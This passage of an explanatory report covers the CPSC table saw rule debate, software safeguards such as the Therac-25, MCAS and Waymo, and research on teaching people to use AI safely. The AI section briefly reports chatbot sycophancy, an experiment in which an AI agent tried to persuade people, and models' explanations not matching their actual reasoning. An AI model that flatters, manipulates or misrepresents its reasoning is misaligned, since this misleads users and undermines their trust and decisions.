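His third argument was that other people pay part of the cost of injuries. Victims bear most of the harm themselves, but Adler estimated that everyone else pays roughly $1 billion a year through insurance premiums, unemployment benefits and taxes. That is about $120 a year for each saw in use, which isn't included in the price of a $150 saw. On its own, this argument would also justify restricting skiing and motorcycling, which raise other people's premiums too. It is stronger for table saws because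 flesh detection lets people keep doing nearly everything they did before.

Consumer Reports' *CR comments to CPSC on table saws SNPR* (2024) argued that the flat injury trend clearly showed an unreasonable risk. The trend is good evidence that the voluntary standard had not solved the problem, but whether the remaining risk is unreasonable depends on the cost of reducing it.

### Informed users and foreseeable misuse

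Both commissioners relied on rulings by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The first, *Aqua Slide* (1978), concerned a safety standard for swimming pool slides. People who went down headfirst could hit the bottom of the pool and be paralyzed. The court held that the CPSC could regulate even a very remote risk of such a severe injury if the standard reduced that risk without making slides much less available or useful. It struck down the required warnings because the agency had too little evidence for their wording, but left the design requirements in place.

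Mohorovic quoted a passage saying that before the agency acts, consumers must "be unaware of either the severity, frequency, or ways of avoiding the risk". If they have accurate information and still take the risk, their judgment may be reasonable. Read literally, however, the passage lets the agency act if consumers misjudge the frequency alone, as Adler thought saw users did. Adler also said that if a warning were always enough, regulators could hardly ever require a safer design.

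In *Southland Mower* (1980), a trade group challenged part of the CPSC's lawn mower standard meant to stop users from defeating a safety shield. The group argued that people who removed shields had chosen to take the risk. The court answered that Congress wanted the agency to count injuries from foreseeable misuse, meaning use that went against the instructions but that a manufacturer could have expected. Assumption of risk, the defense railroads once used against injured brakemen, did not limit what the agency could regulate.

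The court still treated an informed choice as relevant evidence. Its example was a sharp knife, which people reasonably prefer because a dull one is useless for cutting. A flesh-detecting saw is not much like a dull knife, because it cuts dry wood as well as any other saw. Buyers pay more for it and give up some portability and the convenience of cutting wet wood without switching the system off. *Southland Mower* therefore supports a saw mandate, but the agency would still have needed evidence that saw users misjudge the risk. Because of the withdrawal, no court had to decide the question.

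### Training and false security

Several people told the CPSC that training would prevent more injuries than new hardware, and many of them wanted compulsory certification. The agency replied that it has no power to make consumers take a course. It also argued that warnings and education, which tend to fail when people are tired or stressed, should only supplement a safer design where one is feasible. Training may still help saw users, since the nail gun surveys suggest that lessons about a specific tool can be useful.

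Some woodworkers feared that flesh detection would make people careless with other tools too. The agency admitted that it could not predict this, but suggested that people would still dread the small chance that the system would fail and they would lose a finger. That is speculative, because people can easily forget a rare failure they have never seen. The expense of setting off the brake is a more convincing deterrent, because each contact on a SawStop costs the owner about $95 for a new brake cartridge and $30 to $90 for a blade.

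### The cost-benefit estimate

In 2023 the CPSC estimated that the rule would produce net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion from each year's saw sales, counted over the saws' working lives.

The calculation starts with 49,176 medically treated injuries a year, costing $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 each. Bench saws account for $2.2 billion of that, or $411 a year for each of the 5.35 million in use. Over a ten-year life, with future costs discounted at 3 percent a year, this comes to about $3,500 per saw. A system that prevented 90 percent of the harm would save $3,153 per saw.

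The agency estimated that flesh detection would add $193 to $651 to the cost of making a bench saw, plus $118 for replacement parts over the saw's life. It expected table saw sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent, and it also counted the loss to people who would have bought a saw at the old price but not at the new one. Spreading this loss over the saws still sold brings the total cost to $338 to $1,210 per bench saw.

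The CPSC said it assumed 90 percent effectiveness, but its published totals use 100 percent. The table below shows the totals recalculated from the agency's figures for benefits, costs and sales.

| Assumption | Net benefit with high costs | Net benefit with low costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% effective, as published | $1.28 billion | $2.32 billion |
| 90% effective | $1.11 billion | $2.07 billion |
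| 70% effective | $0.78 billion | $1.56 billion |
| 90% effective, leaving out pain and suffering | $0.07 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 90% effective, new saws having a quarter of the average risk | –$0.02 billion | $0.36 billion |

The conclusion would hold even if the system were much less effective. It depends more on the value placed on pain and suffering, which makes up 69 percent of the estimated injury costs and which the agency derived from jury awards in product lawsuits. Leaving out pain and suffering would be unreasonable, because losing a finger is much worse than paying the hospital bill. But nobody can measure its value directly, and the size of the net benefit depends heavily on it.

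The last row, which matters most, uses the special study's injury rate for saws with modular guards, about a quarter of the average for all saws. If the new guards caused that difference, flesh detection would have far fewer injuries left to prevent, and the rule might roughly break even. Product Safety Letter's *Table Saws Reanalysis Could Put Need for NPR into Question* (2019) reported that agency staff recognized this threat to their estimate. But the guards probably caused little of the difference. If the rate was lower because careful woodworkers bought new saws first, the benefit would still come as everyone else replaced theirs, so the rule would probably have been worth its cost.

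Some of the agency's other figures are less reliable. They imply that the average injury on a cabinet saw, the heavy type found in workshops, costs about $246,000, while one on a mid-sized contractor saw costs $46,000. Both saws can take off a finger, so a fivefold difference is hard to believe. The CPSC was also wrong to write that the costs would exceed the benefits if replacement parts cost $36 a year, as the industry estimated, instead of $14. The higher estimate would add only about $190 over the life of a bench saw, which is far too little to change the result.

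The estimate also leaves out what happens to people who no longer buy a saw. If costs were high, about 297,000 fewer bench saws would be sold each year. If a tenth of those would-be buyers built makeshift saws, these would have to be about five times as dangerous as ordinary ones to cancel the rule's net benefit for bench saws. Many of the others would hire a professional or do without, and the agency did not count the injuries this would prevent.

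### Patents and the monopoly objection

A performance standard gives makers little freedom if one company's patents cover every practical design. Commissioner Peter Feldman voted against the 2023 proposal mainly for this reason. SawStop held more than 100 related patents, and Feldman complained that the agency didn't know which were still in force, whether they were essential to the standard, or on what terms others could license them. He asked SawStop and the German firm that had bought it, TTS Tooltechnic Systems, some of these questions in CPSC's *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop* (2023).

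The Bosch case showed that the worry was realistic. In July 2015, SawStop filed a complaint with the U.S. International Trade Commission (USITC), which can block imports that infringe patents. SawStop alleged that Bosch's REAXX saw, which pushed the blade down without braking it, infringed six of its patents. In January 2017, the commission found that Bosch had infringed two of them and banned it from importing and selling the saw.

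Bosch complained that SawStop had amended a pending patent application after learning of Bosch's rival design. Fine Homebuilding's *Bosch Responds to SawStop Lawsuit* (2016) quotes the company as saying the new wording was meant to cover any saw that retracts the blade within 14 milliseconds of detecting contact. At the test speed of 1 meter per second, a finger travels 14 mm in that time, four times the depth the CPSC would have allowed. A saw that retracts its blade after contact would therefore have to do so well within 14 milliseconds to pass. If Bosch described the patent correctly, it would cover every saw that passed this way, whatever its mechanism.

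The CPSC's best evidence of competition was the Felder saw, which reacts before contact. At more than $25,000, it was a weak example for ordinary buyers. In May 2024 SawStop also sued Felder for patent infringement. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) said the suit showed that SawStop intended to act as a "gatekeeper".

SawStop's supporters pointed to its licensing promises. In the 2003 petition, Gass and his partners pledged to charge a royalty of no more than 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price, and they later promised to license anyone who asked once a rule was in place. CPSC staff calculated in 2017 that the royalty would add $37 to $57 to the price of a typical bench saw. But by 2023 the agency said it could not estimate the royalty, and it has no power to set one. Stuart reported in February 2024 that other companies were accusing SawStop of refusing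 licenses (*Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*).

SawStop also offered to give the public its key remaining patent, the "840" patent, if the CPSC made the rule final. The patent expires in 2033, according to ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule*. The offer addressed much of the monopoly objection, but not the questions about the company's other patents. Because the rule was withdrawn, SawStop is not obliged to give up the patent.

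Trumka thought the big makers might already have a design they could use. Bosch, Hitachi, Stanley Black and Decker, and Techtronic had developed flesh detection in a joint venture, which led to at least one viable product. But having rights to that design would not protect them if it infringed SawStop's patents, as the REAXX did.

Small firms faced the greatest risk. Seven of the 23 suppliers counted as small businesses, and the CPSC expected those that could not get a license to leave the market. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) called the CPSC's analysis of these effects deficient and asked for a new one. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Table Saw Standard Would Cost Manufacturers* also warned of a monopoly. A 2024 House bill to block the mandate did not become law.

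The monopoly objection was a strong argument against the 2023 proposal as written, but a weaker one against ever requiring flesh detection, because patents expire. The agency could have required binding license terms before going ahead, or delayed the rule until the main patent expired. During a delay, amputations would have continued at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 a year.

### Pressure through the courts

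Injured users could also sue. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies*, a man who had hurt his hand on a Ryobi table saw argued that the saw was defectively designed because it lacked flesh detection. He won, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. Cost matters in such cases because the jury has to decide whether the maker should reasonably have used the safer design. The CPSC cites the ruling and SawStop's own presentation to support the $150 price estimate.

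A verdict like this makes ordinary saws more expensive to sell, but doesn't require anyone to change them. Fitting flesh detection to the roughly 517,000 bench saws sold each year would cost about $100 million at the CPSC's low estimate. If makers had to absorb that cost, they would need to lose about 100 cases a year, at $1 million each, before adding the system became cheaper than paying the verdicts.

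Lawsuits may even have discouraged makers from selling safer saws. Trumka suspected companies feared that selling a flesh-detecting model would help people injured on their other saws win in court. He offered no direct evidence, but the incentive is plausible, since a company that already sells a safer saw can hardly argue that making one is impractical. A rule covering all new saws would have reduced this problem by ending sales of the less safe models.

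### Table saws in 2026

Cheap saws remain on sale. *Harbor Freight's New $299 Table Saw Brings A Rack-And-Pinion Fence* (Baterna, 2026) describes a new model that costs about a third of the price ENR gave for SawStop's cheapest saw, roughly $899. The 840 patent has about seven years left.

Safety advice for builders still depends mostly on their own care. In December 2026 the National Association of Home Builders published *Power Saw Safety Requires Constant Vigilance*, which warns that experience can make people less vigilant. Its list of best practices covers protective equipment, blade guards, loose clothing, hand placement, kickback and damaged cords, but not flesh-detecting saws.

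## Software safeguards in machines, aircraft and cars, 1980s to 2026

The brake on a flesh-detecting saw responds to a single electrical signal. Since the 1980s, engineers have also built safeguards in which software uses sensor readings to determine whether to act, for example by braking one wheel of a skidding car. These safeguards can prevent dangers that no fixed guard could, often without any effort from the user. But the software can also fail to act when it should, or act when it shouldn't, and the user may be unable to tell.

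### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in 1982. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machines gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and that at least three died from the effects.

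The machine treated shallow tumors with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the radiation and evened out the rest. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The great danger was the strong beam coming on without the target and filter in its path.

The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate electrical circuits to guard against this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode as four in a billion but did not justify the figure.

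In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons. This was a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen. The display showed the corrected treatment and a message that the beam was ready.

By then the software had begun setting the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It should have started again if the operator changed the treatment during that time, but a programming error made it check for changes only in the first part of the process. The operator, who had typed these entries many times, finished within eight seconds. Another part of the program did register the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine then fired a beam with X-ray settings and no target or filter in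 the way.

The machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the operator's manual didn't explain. The radiation had overwhelmed the detector, so the display also showed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units the operator had entered. She pressed "P" for "proceed", and the machine fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000. The patient died five months later. Within three weeks of this accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

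The machine stopped often, usually for reasons unrelated to patient safety. Operators normally responded by pressing "P", which could restart it up to five times in a row. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. At that rate, an operator would dismiss about 10,000 harmless messages in a working year. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

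More practice would have made this accident more likely, because only a fast typist could trigger the fault. The Therac-20 had the same programming error, and students at the University of Chicago kept setting it off by editing in unusual ways. But the Therac-20's separate circuits blew fuses and kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. In January 1987 a different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was above zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

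The final repairs included an interlock on the turntable and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. AECL also replaced the codes with meaningful messages and made operators re-enter the whole treatment after any dose-related stop. Leveson and Turner argue that fixing each error as it appeared could never have made the machine safe, because complex software always contains another one. They advise engineers to keep the standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. The Therac-20 is good evidence for that advice, since it had the same software error but also had hardware interlocks, and nobody was hurt.

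### Stability control and skid training

Electronic stability control is a much more successful software safeguard. It detects when a car is starting to slide and brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power. If the rear of a car slides outward on a left-hand bend, braking the right front wheel helps straighten it. A driver cannot do this because one pedal works all the brakes. Webb (2025) notes in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* that drivers often don't know the system has stepped in.

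Stability control has been standard on new American cars since the 2012 model year. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016) reports that the system cuts the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half. NHTSA's estimates are 38 percent for cars and 56 percent for SUVs, which are more likely to roll over.

For NHTSA, Webb compared 136 models just before and just after they gained stability control, leaving out models that changed in other important ways at the same time. Among vehicles in police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015, those with the system were 47.7 percent less likely to have been in a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover. The odds of such a crash were 48.4 percent lower with the system, which fits the main result. Webb gives this reduction as 51.6 percent, but that number is the ratio of the odds with the system to the odds without it.

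Webb adjusted for speed, so the estimate would miss any extra rollovers among people who drive faster because they trust the system. Studies of crashes per registered vehicle would include this risk compensation, and they also found large reductions. Stability control is therefore one of the best-supported automatic safeguards in any machine, although it spreads slowly. In 2014 it was available on 47 percent of registered vehicles, and IIHS reports a forecast that the share won't reach 95 percent until 2032.

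Skid courses try to solve the same problem by teaching drivers to regain control themselves. Norway made such a course compulsory for new drivers until the end of the 1980s, and an evaluation found that they had more crashes after taking it. The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014) also cites a pooled analysis of six studies of emergency-skills training, which found that crash rates rose by 12 percent among car drivers and 45 percent among ambulance drivers.

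The usual explanation is overconfidence. Drivers rarely need to correct a skid, so they lose the skill but still believe they have it. Someone who once took a course may set out on a snowy night when an untrained driver would stay at home. The courses are also too short to make the right reactions automatic, as SWOV's *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* points out, and some of those reactions go against instinct.

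Gregersen tested part of this explanation in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill* (1996). He randomly assigned learners to two groups, each of which trained for 30 minutes. One group practiced braking and swerving to become as skilled as possible, while the other did exercises meant to show them how limited and unpredictable their skill was. A week later, the first group rated their own skill higher than the second group did, but performed no better.

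The experiment did not measure crashes, and a large Finnish study casts doubt on the last step of the argument, that greater confidence leads to more crashes. After Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990, researchers sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half of them licensed before the change, and about three quarters replied. *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply decrease safety* reported that the course had no effect on crashes on slippery roads. In a smaller survey, drivers who had taken the course were more confident and less afraid of such roads. Confidence can therefore rise without causing more crashes, perhaps because some drivers don't take more risks when they feel more confident. Overconfidence remains a plausible reason for the Norwegian result, but the safest conclusion is that short skid courses don't help and sometimes do harm.

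### Automatic emergency braking

Stability control corrects a car that is already sliding, while automatic emergency braking helps a driver who hasn't seen a danger. Cameras or radar detect a car or pedestrian ahead, and the system warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does too little. It shouldn't brake at the slightest sign of danger, because a car that stops suddenly for a harmless object may be hit from behind.

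In April 2024 NHTSA issued a performance standard that requires automatic emergency braking, including pedestrian detection and a collision warning, on new cars and light trucks. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. The main carmakers' association asked the agency to reconsider, and sued when it refused. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the Trump administration reviewed the rule. As of March 2026 the case was still on hold and the 2029 deadline was unchanged.

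NHTSA expected the automatic emergency braking rule to save at least 360 lives a year, about 1 percent of US road deaths in 2019, according to Ford Authority's *Trump Admin Delays Biden Era Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). The technology as a whole may save more, because many new cars already had some form of automatic braking before the rule. The estimate of 360 is a forecast, and the evidence for it is weaker than the crash records that support stability control.

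### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model, and they sat higher, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. If a plane's nose rises too far, the wings lose lift. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

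MCAS could act on readings from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* describes how MCAS then forced both planes into repeated dives until the pilots could no longer recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

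Boeing relied on pilots to notice and correct a false activation of MCAS, but did not mention the system in the crew manuals. According to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*, Boeing also tried to persuade regulators not to require simulator training, which would have cost airlines more. The table of contents of the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* lists Boeing's rejection of an MCAS indicator light and "A Plan to Downplay MCAS".

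Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds, Courthouse News reports. But in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator. The pilot found the condition "catastrophic", according to CBS News, and Boeing recorded the result in six internal reports without telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its customers. An airline pilot who had never heard of MCAS and faced several warnings at once could hardly have been expected to respond faster.

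The FAA required MCAS to use two sensors before the plane could fly again (KSL's *US House report*). With two, the program can compare the readings and stay off if they disagree. Suppose each sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both will be wrong on only one flight in 10 billion. They may not be fully independent, since ice could affect both sensors. A fault in either sensor also now disables MCAS, which would happen on about one flight in 50,000, but that is a good trade if pilots can fly safely without MCAS.

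When MCAS malfunctioned, it made the plane more dangerous than it would have been without the safeguard, whereas a saw with a broken guard is usually no more dangerous than a saw without one. Pilots no longer had to correct the nose-up tendency themselves, but they had to learn to recognize a false activation and stop it quickly. Boeing had treated the software as a way to avoid training, but in January 2020 it agreed to support simulator training for every MAX pilot.

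### Supervising a car that mostly drives itself

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. But once people start using such technology, they tend to trust it too much and stop paying attention, according to AgriNews (2023). The first fatal crash came in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went under a truck crossing the road in Florida.

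Better automation can make drivers less attentive, which offsets some of the gain in safety. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 500 miles and the driver is inattentive 10 percent of the time. The driver will miss one mistake every 5,000 miles. If engineers reduce the mistakes to one every 5,000 miles, but the driver is now inattentive half the time, the driver will miss one every 10,000 miles, so making the software ten times as reliable makes the car only twice as safe.

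Driver monitoring is meant to keep drivers attentive while the car's automation is on. Some systems use a sensor in the steering wheel to check that the driver's hands are on it, and others use a camera to track the driver's eyes or head. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings and may eventually switch the automation off. Tesla's early system checked only for hands on the wheel, and some drivers fooled it easily. A camera is harder to fool, but it can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

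NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. It found that Autopilot did so much of the driving that drivers came to trust it, but did too little to keep them involved. NHTSA called this a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority". In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that Tesla concluded Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances.

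The remedy was a software update that made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the Autosteer steering feature away from highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention (Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*). Software can reach existing machines far faster than rollover frames reached old tractors. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 98 percent of the 2,031,220 cars had the update by January 2025.

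Quick delivery does not guarantee that a remedy works. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked, and CBT News reports that the agency was concerned about 20 crashes in updated cars. One of the changes, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, was not the default setting, and drivers could reverse it even while driving. In March 2026 NHTSA stepped up a separate investigation, by then covering about 3.2 million cars, of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving software (CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026)). The agency is concerned that the software may not detect when visibility is too poor or warn the driver (FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026)).

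These investigations show how the systems can fail, but not whether partial automation raises or lowers the number of crashes overall. Twenty crashes could be many or few, depending on how far people had driven. A fair comparison would also need to cover the same kinds of road, because drivers use these systems mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

### Waymo's driverless cars

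Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to supervise them. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers in the same five areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | –82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | –82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | –95% |

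Waymo has a stake in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. Waymo takes its own crash counts from reports that NHTSA requires, and lists which crashes it included. The human figures come from police records, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward because police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

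An independent IIHS analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, also favors the cars. The researchers counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. They judged which crashes were serious enough themselves, because Waymo has to report even trivial contact that human drivers would usually ignore.

The comparison is with an average that includes drunk or exhausted drivers and old cars without stability control. A sober, careful driver in a new car would do better. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, possibly because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The data are of little use for comparing deaths, because at the 2024 national rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, human drivers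 would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

The human figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that several had driven into construction zones. Another had moved to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order didn't apply. The company had already paused freeway rides once that year, also after safety problems on freeways.

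A car can be much safer than human drivers on ordinary streets and still handle a rare situation badly, so the ban is consistent with the injury figures. A human driver who misreads a construction zone makes one mistake, but Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a fault in one can recur in many others until engineers correct it. Waymo can also withdraw all its cars from freeways at once, which no regulator could do with human drivers. Its passengers don't supervise the cars and need no training, so the company and the authorities that license it are responsible for finding such faults.

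## Teaching people to use AI safely, 2022 to 2026

Unlike a Waymo passenger, someone who uses a chatbot has to catch its mistakes. Most people who tried ChatGPT after OpenAI released it in November 2022 had no instruction in how to use it. Chatbots like it run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use those patterns to write answers. The answers are usually fluent whether or not they are correct, so it is hard for users to tell when to be careful.

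AI companies, schools and employers mostly give users the same advice:

- Check important answers against another source.
- Keep passwords, trade secrets and other people's private details out of prompts, because the provider may store them.
- Watch for flattery, manipulation and deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made with AI.
- Supervise agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending email or deleting files.

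A chatbot usually displays a warning that it can make mistakes. The provider's terms of use typically make the user responsible for checking answers and forbid harmful uses. Schools and employers also teach safe use in courses, often called "AI literacy". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends that such courses correct specific misconceptions. For example, users often don't know that a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer.

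### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The European Union made some of this teaching a legal duty. Since February 2, 2025, Article 4 of its AI Act has applied to companies that provide AI systems and organizations that use them. It originally required them to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. The Act defines this as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks.

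In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final amendment, part of a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept a weaker duty. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). Organizations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording side by side.

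The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old text already required only best efforts. But a regulator will now find it harder to argue that a company's training was insufficient. National authorities have been able to request evidence of compliance since August 2, 2026, and *El AI Act te exige formar en IA desde febrero* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) advises small firms to keep records of what they did. Such records, like those of saw training in Ohio, can protect an employer even if the training prevents no harm.

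Article 4 also doesn't apply to people who use AI privately. An accountant's employer has to support training for the office chatbot, but nobody has to teach the accountant to use the same chatbot at home for medical questions. Similarly, American law doesn't require anyone to train homeowners to use lawn mowers.

### Warnings

Several experiments have tested whether warnings reduce misplaced trust in AI. The largest concerned sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as justified. They randomly assigned each person to see no label or one of three banners above the chat. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was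 AI. The other two added that it might agree with users who were wrong, and one of these also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. They reduced people's belief that they had been in the right by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and did not clearly change people's willingness to apologize or make amends. The researchers measured all this right after the chat, so nobody knows how long the drop in trust lasted.

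Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that labels change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence. The contrast is less certain than they suggest, because 0.09 is not much smaller than 0.11. The data are also consistent with a reduction of up to 0.20 in people's belief that they were right. But even that would only move the average user to about the 42nd percentile of those who saw no label, so a label would still do little to counter a chatbot that keeps taking the user's side.

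A smaller study of disclaimers, *The Transparency Trap* (2026), collected 378 ratings of AI-written advice. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 and stayed high whatever the disclaimer.

Stronger warnings can also backfire. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI system that gradually got worse. Urging participants to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

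For example, suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, so a user who accepts every answer makes 10 errors. A warning leads the user to reject half of the wrong answers, but also a tenth of the correct ones. If the user's own answers are right half the time, the total rises to 12 errors: 5 wrong answers accepted, 2.5 wrong answers replaced with other wrong ones, and 4.5 correct answers replaced with wrong ones. Caution therefore reduces errors only if users can tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

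Some users already trust AI too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who took quizzes with ChatGPT, found that about 15 percent of attempts failed because students ignored a correct suggestion, while only about 4 percent failed because they followed bad advice.

### Lessons

Short lessons have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high school seniors to read or not read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. The students then solved math puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They followed the wrong suggestions 52.1 percent of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the text made students ignore more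 of the correct suggestions.

A longer and more practical lesson did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how chatbots fail, then practiced judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

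Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the poor prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7 percent. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. They also got modestly better final scores. The school assigned whole classes to the two groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand, but the gap in follow-up questions is large and matches what the workshop taught.

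In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch a video on the history of AI or play a game in which they took the part of a language model in training. Immediately afterwards, an AI agent tried to get each person to donate to charity, hand over money for no good reason, or book a particular hotel. Compared with the video, the game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 65 percent). If the agent would otherwise persuade half of its targets, this reduction would lower the share to about 37 percent. But the result combines all three situations, and resisting an appeal for a genuine charity isn't a safety benefit.

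The best evidence on how long the effects of lessons last comes from Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to no lesson or one of five short ones. People with no lesson recognized 61.3 percent of the fake images. A written list of telltale errors raised this to 68.8 percent, and the same list with example pictures raised it to 74.3 percent, without making people more suspicious of real photographs. The other three lessons (a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes images) had no significant effect.

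Two weeks later, none of the lessons made a significant difference. Some of the benefit may have survived, since about a quarter of the participants had dropped out, which made a small effect harder to detect. Judging by the test results, someone who had seen the illustrated list initially had about a 66 percent chance of outscoring someone with no lesson, where 50 percent would mean no effect. After two weeks the chance was about 56 percent. Fakes are also improving, so a list of telltale errors can become outdated even if people remember it.

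The more successful AI lessons were narrow, like nail gun training. They let people practice a task or taught them specific signs to look for. But people had to complete these lessons as part of a study, and most of the tests took place within minutes or days of the lesson.

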